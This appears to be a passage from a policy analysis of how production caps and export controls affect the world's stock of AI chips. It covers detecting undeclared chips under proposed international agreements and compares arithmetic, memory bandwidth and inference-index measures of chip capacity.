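Under a denial control, other buyers take the chips that the target can't have, so the target's old chips become a smaller part of the world's stock every year. A worldwide production cap removes this effect because those chips are never made. The more the cap cuts production, the longer existing chips make up most of the stock.

The table starts again from a stock of 1 and sales of 0.6 in the past year.

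| Production allowed each year | World stock after two years | Share made before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, stock grows by a factor of 2.5 | 6.25 | 16% |
| The past year's level | 2.2 | 45% |
| Half of that level | 1.6 | 63% |
| None | 1 | 100% |

In every row, the cap slows the growth of computing power. Freezing production at the past year's level leaves the world with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Governments that only want to slow AI's progress can get much of this effect without knowing where the old chips are. They need an inventory of those chips if they want to prevent particular uses of computing power, such as training runs above a certain size, because the old chips could be used for those too.

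A cap's effect also depends on how it counts chips. If it fixed the number of chips and each year's chips were 1.35 times as fast as the previous year's, new chips would make up half of the stock after 14 months instead of 20. Such a cap would bring the stock under control sooner but slow total growth less.

Announcing a cap in advance also enlarges the exempt stock. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 during a year of negotiations, and the treaty then limits annual production to 0.6 times the pre-negotiation stock, new chips would take over four years to make up half the total. The delay could be longer, since every buyer would have a reason to order early.

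### What the proposals do about existing chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include production caps. It divides enforcement into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

In their comparison, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues has a cap, export controls and production tracking, but no method for detecting hidden chips. It would let regulators seize illicit chips, but they would have to find them first. This is a serious gap in a plan built around a cap, because old chips would remain a large part of the stock for years.

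The other plan with a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts from the existing chips. It sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban any group of chips totalling more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

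The limit is as low as 16 because 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 37 days, on the assumptions behind the earlier GPT-4 calculation. Sixteen would need more than six years, and 10,000 less than four days. A thousand H100s are about one fifty-thousandth of the stock expected at the end of 2026, so an agreement with this threshold could fail even if inspectors had found 99.9% of the old chips.

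The number of chips that could stay hidden is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 3.36 million chips could fill more than 300 sites of that size. Most of their owners are presumably ordinary businesses that would declare their chips if the law required it, so these figures are an upper limit rather than an estimate.

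Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training needs less computing power. Smaller sites look more like other buildings, and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control new chips well with today's technology, because so few companies make them and, in the worst case, governments could halt production. If governments control new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

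Other papers describe how to verify controls on chip production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that factories don't exceed a maximum number of chips, and factory closures that other countries can confirm from satellite images and electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cameras, interviews with employees, inventory audits and a record of every transfer along the supply chain. None of these measures would locate a chip that left the factory before the records began.

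Governments could make that search much smaller by tracking chips before they agree on any cap. Suppose a register of new chips starts when the stock is 52 million H100e, the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and a cap follows two years later. The stock in use would then be 325 million H100e, but inspectors would have to look for only the original 52 million, because the register would already list the rest.

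## Whether the argument holds for inference

The growth factors so far all measure peak arithmetic, which is a fair guide to how quickly a group of chips can train a model. Inference, or running a finished model, has different hardware requirements, and some older chips are better at it than you would expect from their H100e count. These chips could therefore stay important for longer than the formulas imply.

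Figures for the share of computing power that goes to inference are scarce. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts it at roughly two thirds in 2026, and ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand implies about three quarters. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that a test based only on training would miss most of what the chips do.

### Why older chips can do this work

Unlike a large training run, inference is easy to split across locations. Each request needs only one copy of the model, and the copies don't have to exchange data. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it. An owner with 8,000 H100s scattered over ten cities could run a thousand copies, although the same chips would be a poor training cluster.

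Inference also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading all of Kimi's parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process all the tokens of a user's input together, so an input of 8,000 tokens needs only one pass through the parameters, and most of that pass is spent on arithmetic. But the model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, or 0.87 seconds, during which the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

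Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because one pass can produce the next token for all of them. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the limit again at about 870 simultaneous users per rack, or at 130 with inputs of 25,000 tokens. So bandwidth often limits speed, but arithmetic can also be the limit for a busy operator.

### Test-time compute

Developers used to improve a model's answers mainly by training it for longer or making it larger. They can now also have it use more computing power on each question, either to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and keep the best one. This extra computing power is called test-time compute.

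Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 10% of attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. If attempts succeed independently, at least one of twenty will be correct 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), but twenty attempts take twenty times as much computation as one. An owner with twenty times as many chips therefore gets much better results from the same model.

This makes the capacity to run models matter in much the same way as the capacity to train them. A country with a good model but few chips has to choose between serving many users and giving hard questions enough time. Old chips also contribute more to new models than they used to, because modern training partly consists of generating attempts at problems and reinforcing the successful ones. Chips too slow or too scattered for the rest of training can still generate these attempts.

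### Counting chips by bandwidth

The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, is the strongest evidence that installed chips matter more for inference. Its arithmetic is slow, but its nominal memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100.

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth, terabytes a second | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
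| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Huawei 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

The 1.495 million H20s in Epoch AI's sales table equal 224,000 H100s by arithmetic but 1.79 million by bandwidth, eight times as many.

The next table repeats the earlier estimate of China's share of the stock but counts each chip by its nominal bandwidth. It again covers only official sales and Huawei's output, and it assumes that chips installed before 2022 had the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as the A100.

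| Date | China's share by arithmetic | China's share by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 11.6% | 12% |
| End of 2023 | 11.4% | 12% |
| End of 2024 | 7.5% | 18% |
| September 2025 | 6.0% | 15% |

China's share of the world's bandwidth rose by half in the year after the United States tightened its rules. It then fell as other countries received Blackwell chips, but in September 2025 it was still higher than when the controls began. The H20 accounts for nearly all the difference between the two measures. Without that chip, China's share of bandwidth would have been about 6%.

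The result doesn't depend much on the exact specifications. The sales table combines the H100 and the H200, which has faster memory, in one row. If every chip in that row from July 2024 onwards was an H200, China's share in September 2025 was 14%. If the H20's bandwidth were no better than the H100's, the share would be between 13 and 14%. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points by either measure.

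### How much the H20 is really worth

Bandwidth overstates what an H20 can do, because the chip reaches its arithmetic limit with relatively few users. Matching the bandwidth of one GB200 rack takes 144 H20s. On Epoch AI's formulas, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, those H20s would reach their arithmetic limit at fewer than 50 simultaneous users, compared with about 870 for the rack. An operator who served so few people with 144 chips would waste most of the investment, and with more users the H20's weak arithmetic performance would limit speed.

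For inference, an H20 is worth between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s. It is near the top of that range when a few users share each group of chips and want quick answers, and near the bottom when many users send long new documents. If an H20 is worth half an H100, and every other chip is still counted by its arithmetic performance, China's share in September 2025 was about 9%.

Chinese companies might get more out of the H20 by pairing it with other chips. They could, for example, use Huawei's 950PRs to process the input and H20s to write the answers. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth varies substantially between AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor), depending on the task and the model. The paper therefore expects data centres to combine more kinds of specialised hardware.

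The H20s also matter less as the stock grows. They provided about 9% of the world's bandwidth in September 2025. In the same recount, the world's bandwidth had grown by a factor of 2.8 over the preceding year. Another year of growth at that rate, without further H20 deliveries, would reduce the H20s' share to about 3%.

### The Inference Performance Index

A better measure would account for arithmetic, memory and the links between chips together. Li (2026) introduced one for Epoch AI in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once.

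According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the findings, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text and about 1,000 new ones. The system has already processed the earlier text and cached the intermediate results. The estimate depends on the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and whether the chip can calculate with less precise numbers.

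On this index, a GB300, the later of Nvidia's two main Blackwell designs, has 8 times the capacity of an H200, but by the usual measure it counts as only 2.5 H100e. Part of the gap comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 can do it three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, while the H200 has no dedicated circuits for it. At 4 bits, a GB300 does about 7.6 times as many operations a second as an H200 does at 8 bits.

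Linking more chips also frees memory on each one, because they can share a single copy of the model. A server of eight H200s has about 1.13 terabytes of memory. Loading a model the size of Kimi K2.6 leaves 0.63 terabytes for users' cached text, or 78 gigabytes per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, and loading the same model leaves 280 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 can therefore hold 3.6 times as much cached text as an H200, although it has only about twice as much memory.

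In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's sales estimates and estimated that capacity for agent inference grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Peak 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6.

These factors compare the stock of all chips sold up to each date, so the formula applies to them directly. Chips sold during the year made up 1 − 1/4.6, or 78%, of agent inference capacity, compared with 62% of arithmetic capacity. Quarterly sales of inference capacity grew by a factor of only 3.3, and using that figure in the formula would understate the year's share at 70%.

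The lower factor is a better guide to the next year. If yearly additions also grow by a factor of 3.3, the stock of inference capacity will grow by a factor of 3.6 in the year to mid-2027, and new chips will make up 72% of that stock. Li expects a slowdown because the move to Blackwell brought an unusually large gain. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should increase each chip's capacity by a factor of about 2.2.

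By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided 73% of agent inference capacity but only 50% of arithmetic capacity. Google's latest TPU, the v7, provided another 14% of inference capacity. All other chips, including every A100, H100 and H20 and all those from Huawei and Amazon, provided the remaining 13%. If the index is right, the H20 hardly matters for the most demanding agents.

### Testing the index

The index is based on chip specifications and a model of how chips behave, and it leaves out software quality. When the researchers checked it by running an AI model called Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the predicted speed. Suppose every Blackwell chip in the 2026 stock has half its estimated capacity, while all other chips and the entire 2025 stock keep their full estimates. Capacity would still have grown by a factor of 2.9, and new chips would make up 66% of it. This test is deliberately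 harsh, because Blackwell chips were already part of the 2025 stock and older chips probably also fall short of their predicted speeds.

The choice of workload is harder to settle. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, say that agents with long contexts now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. In their own benchmark, over 95% of the input comes from the cache, which supports Li's assumption that most of the text is old. But 262,000 tokens is well above the length of requests in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. Those requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000.

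Shorter requests don't necessarily favour old chips, however. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that a megawatt can support many more agents with Blackwell chips than with Hopper chips. Nvidia claims that the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 uses about twice as much power as an H200, so this would mean up to 40 times as many agents per chip. This is the manufacturer's own best case, with one model and one speed requirement, but it suggests that old chips do particularly badly when every agent has to respond quickly.

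The measures of inference can be compared with the arithmetic for the same period or with Epoch AI's longer trends.

| What is counted | Growth factor per year | New share after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, year to September 2025 | 3.4 | 70% |
| Bandwidth, year to September 2025 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Bandwidth, Epoch AI's trend | 4.1 | 76% |
| Tokens from a model like Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's trend | 3.4 | 71% |
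| Arithmetic, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Agent inference index, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 78% |

Bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic according to one of the two bandwidth figures, and more quickly according to the other. The figures may cover different years or chips. But even by the lower figure, new chips provide almost two thirds of total bandwidth after a year.

Worldwide, the argument therefore holds about as well for inference as for training, and better for agents with long contexts. The index deserves more weight than bandwidth alone because it includes both bandwidth and the other limits. Bandwidth is more informative about a country with large numbers of one unusual chip. American rules that targeted arithmetic performance left China with far more inference capacity than the H100e count shows, at least until Blackwell became common elsewhere.

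### What a fixed stock can run

A small share of the world's inference capacity can still be a lot of capacity. The country in the earlier example had 1 million H100e and received no more chips. Suppose these are all H200s and each does an eighth as much work as a Blackwell chip, in line with the index.

Epoch AI estimates how much text the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6. Scaling that estimate down gives the capacity of the country's H200s. The last column is based on the assumption that each agent writes 35 tokens a second without pausing.

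| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | All 3.4 million Blackwell chips, tokens a second | 1 million H200s, tokens a second | Agents running at once on the H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 735 million | 21 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 221 million | 6.3 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 18 million | 525,000 |

The last row is probably too low for coding agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the model processes the whole input from scratch for each request, while agents reuse most of it from the cache.

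With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the country could produce 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta employees, who are heavy users, each used about 1 million output tokens a day. At that rate, the old chips could supply 19 million people if use were spread evenly over the day, or about 6 million if everyone worked the same eight hours.

Falling costs let the same chips do more each year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI finding that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 13 each year. The researchers tracked the cheapest way to score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, so the rate may differ for agents' work. Some of the saving comes from better chips, so owners of old chips don't get all of it. Heffernan cites a 49% annual increase in AI chip performance per dollar. Removing that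 leaves a factor of about 9, which includes any fall in suppliers' profit margins as well as better models and software.

If efficiency only doubles each year, the 525,000 agents become 2.1 million after two years. A ninefold gain each year, which is an extreme case, would bring them to more than 40 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models.

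Other countries gain from the same improvements and also have new chips. If the country starts with 10% of the world's capacity to run agents, and new chips alone multiply the world's capacity by 4.6 in a year, the country's share falls to 2.2%, instead of the 4% calculated earlier for a growth factor of 2.5.

An old stock of chips can therefore sustain ordinary uses such as chat, translation and programming help, as long as people are satisfied with models of roughly today's size. It also suits work that doesn't need quick answers, such as sorting documents or searching a large body of code overnight. A developer can also use it to keep improving a small model.

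Some dangerous uses need very few chips. In the least favourable row of the table, 1,000 agents working around the clock would need about 1,900 H200s. Satellites could easily miss a site that small. Neither the dilution of the old stock nor a halt in new deliveries removes the danger of a thousand agents looking for flaws in other people's software.

The old stock can't keep up with growing demand. Epoch AI found that token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while the supply from all the world's chips grows 3.4-fold. A country without new chips would have to meet similar growth in demand through efficiency alone, or ration access. Longer tasks make this harder, since lengthening inputs from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the number of agents in the table by a factor of 12.

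Larger models are a further problem. A model with ten times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6 would need 5 terabytes of memory, which is too much for four H200 servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside a GB300 rack. The country could still run such a model, but slowly and for relatively few users. It would also have little capacity left for the long reasoning and repeated attempts that its rivals could use.
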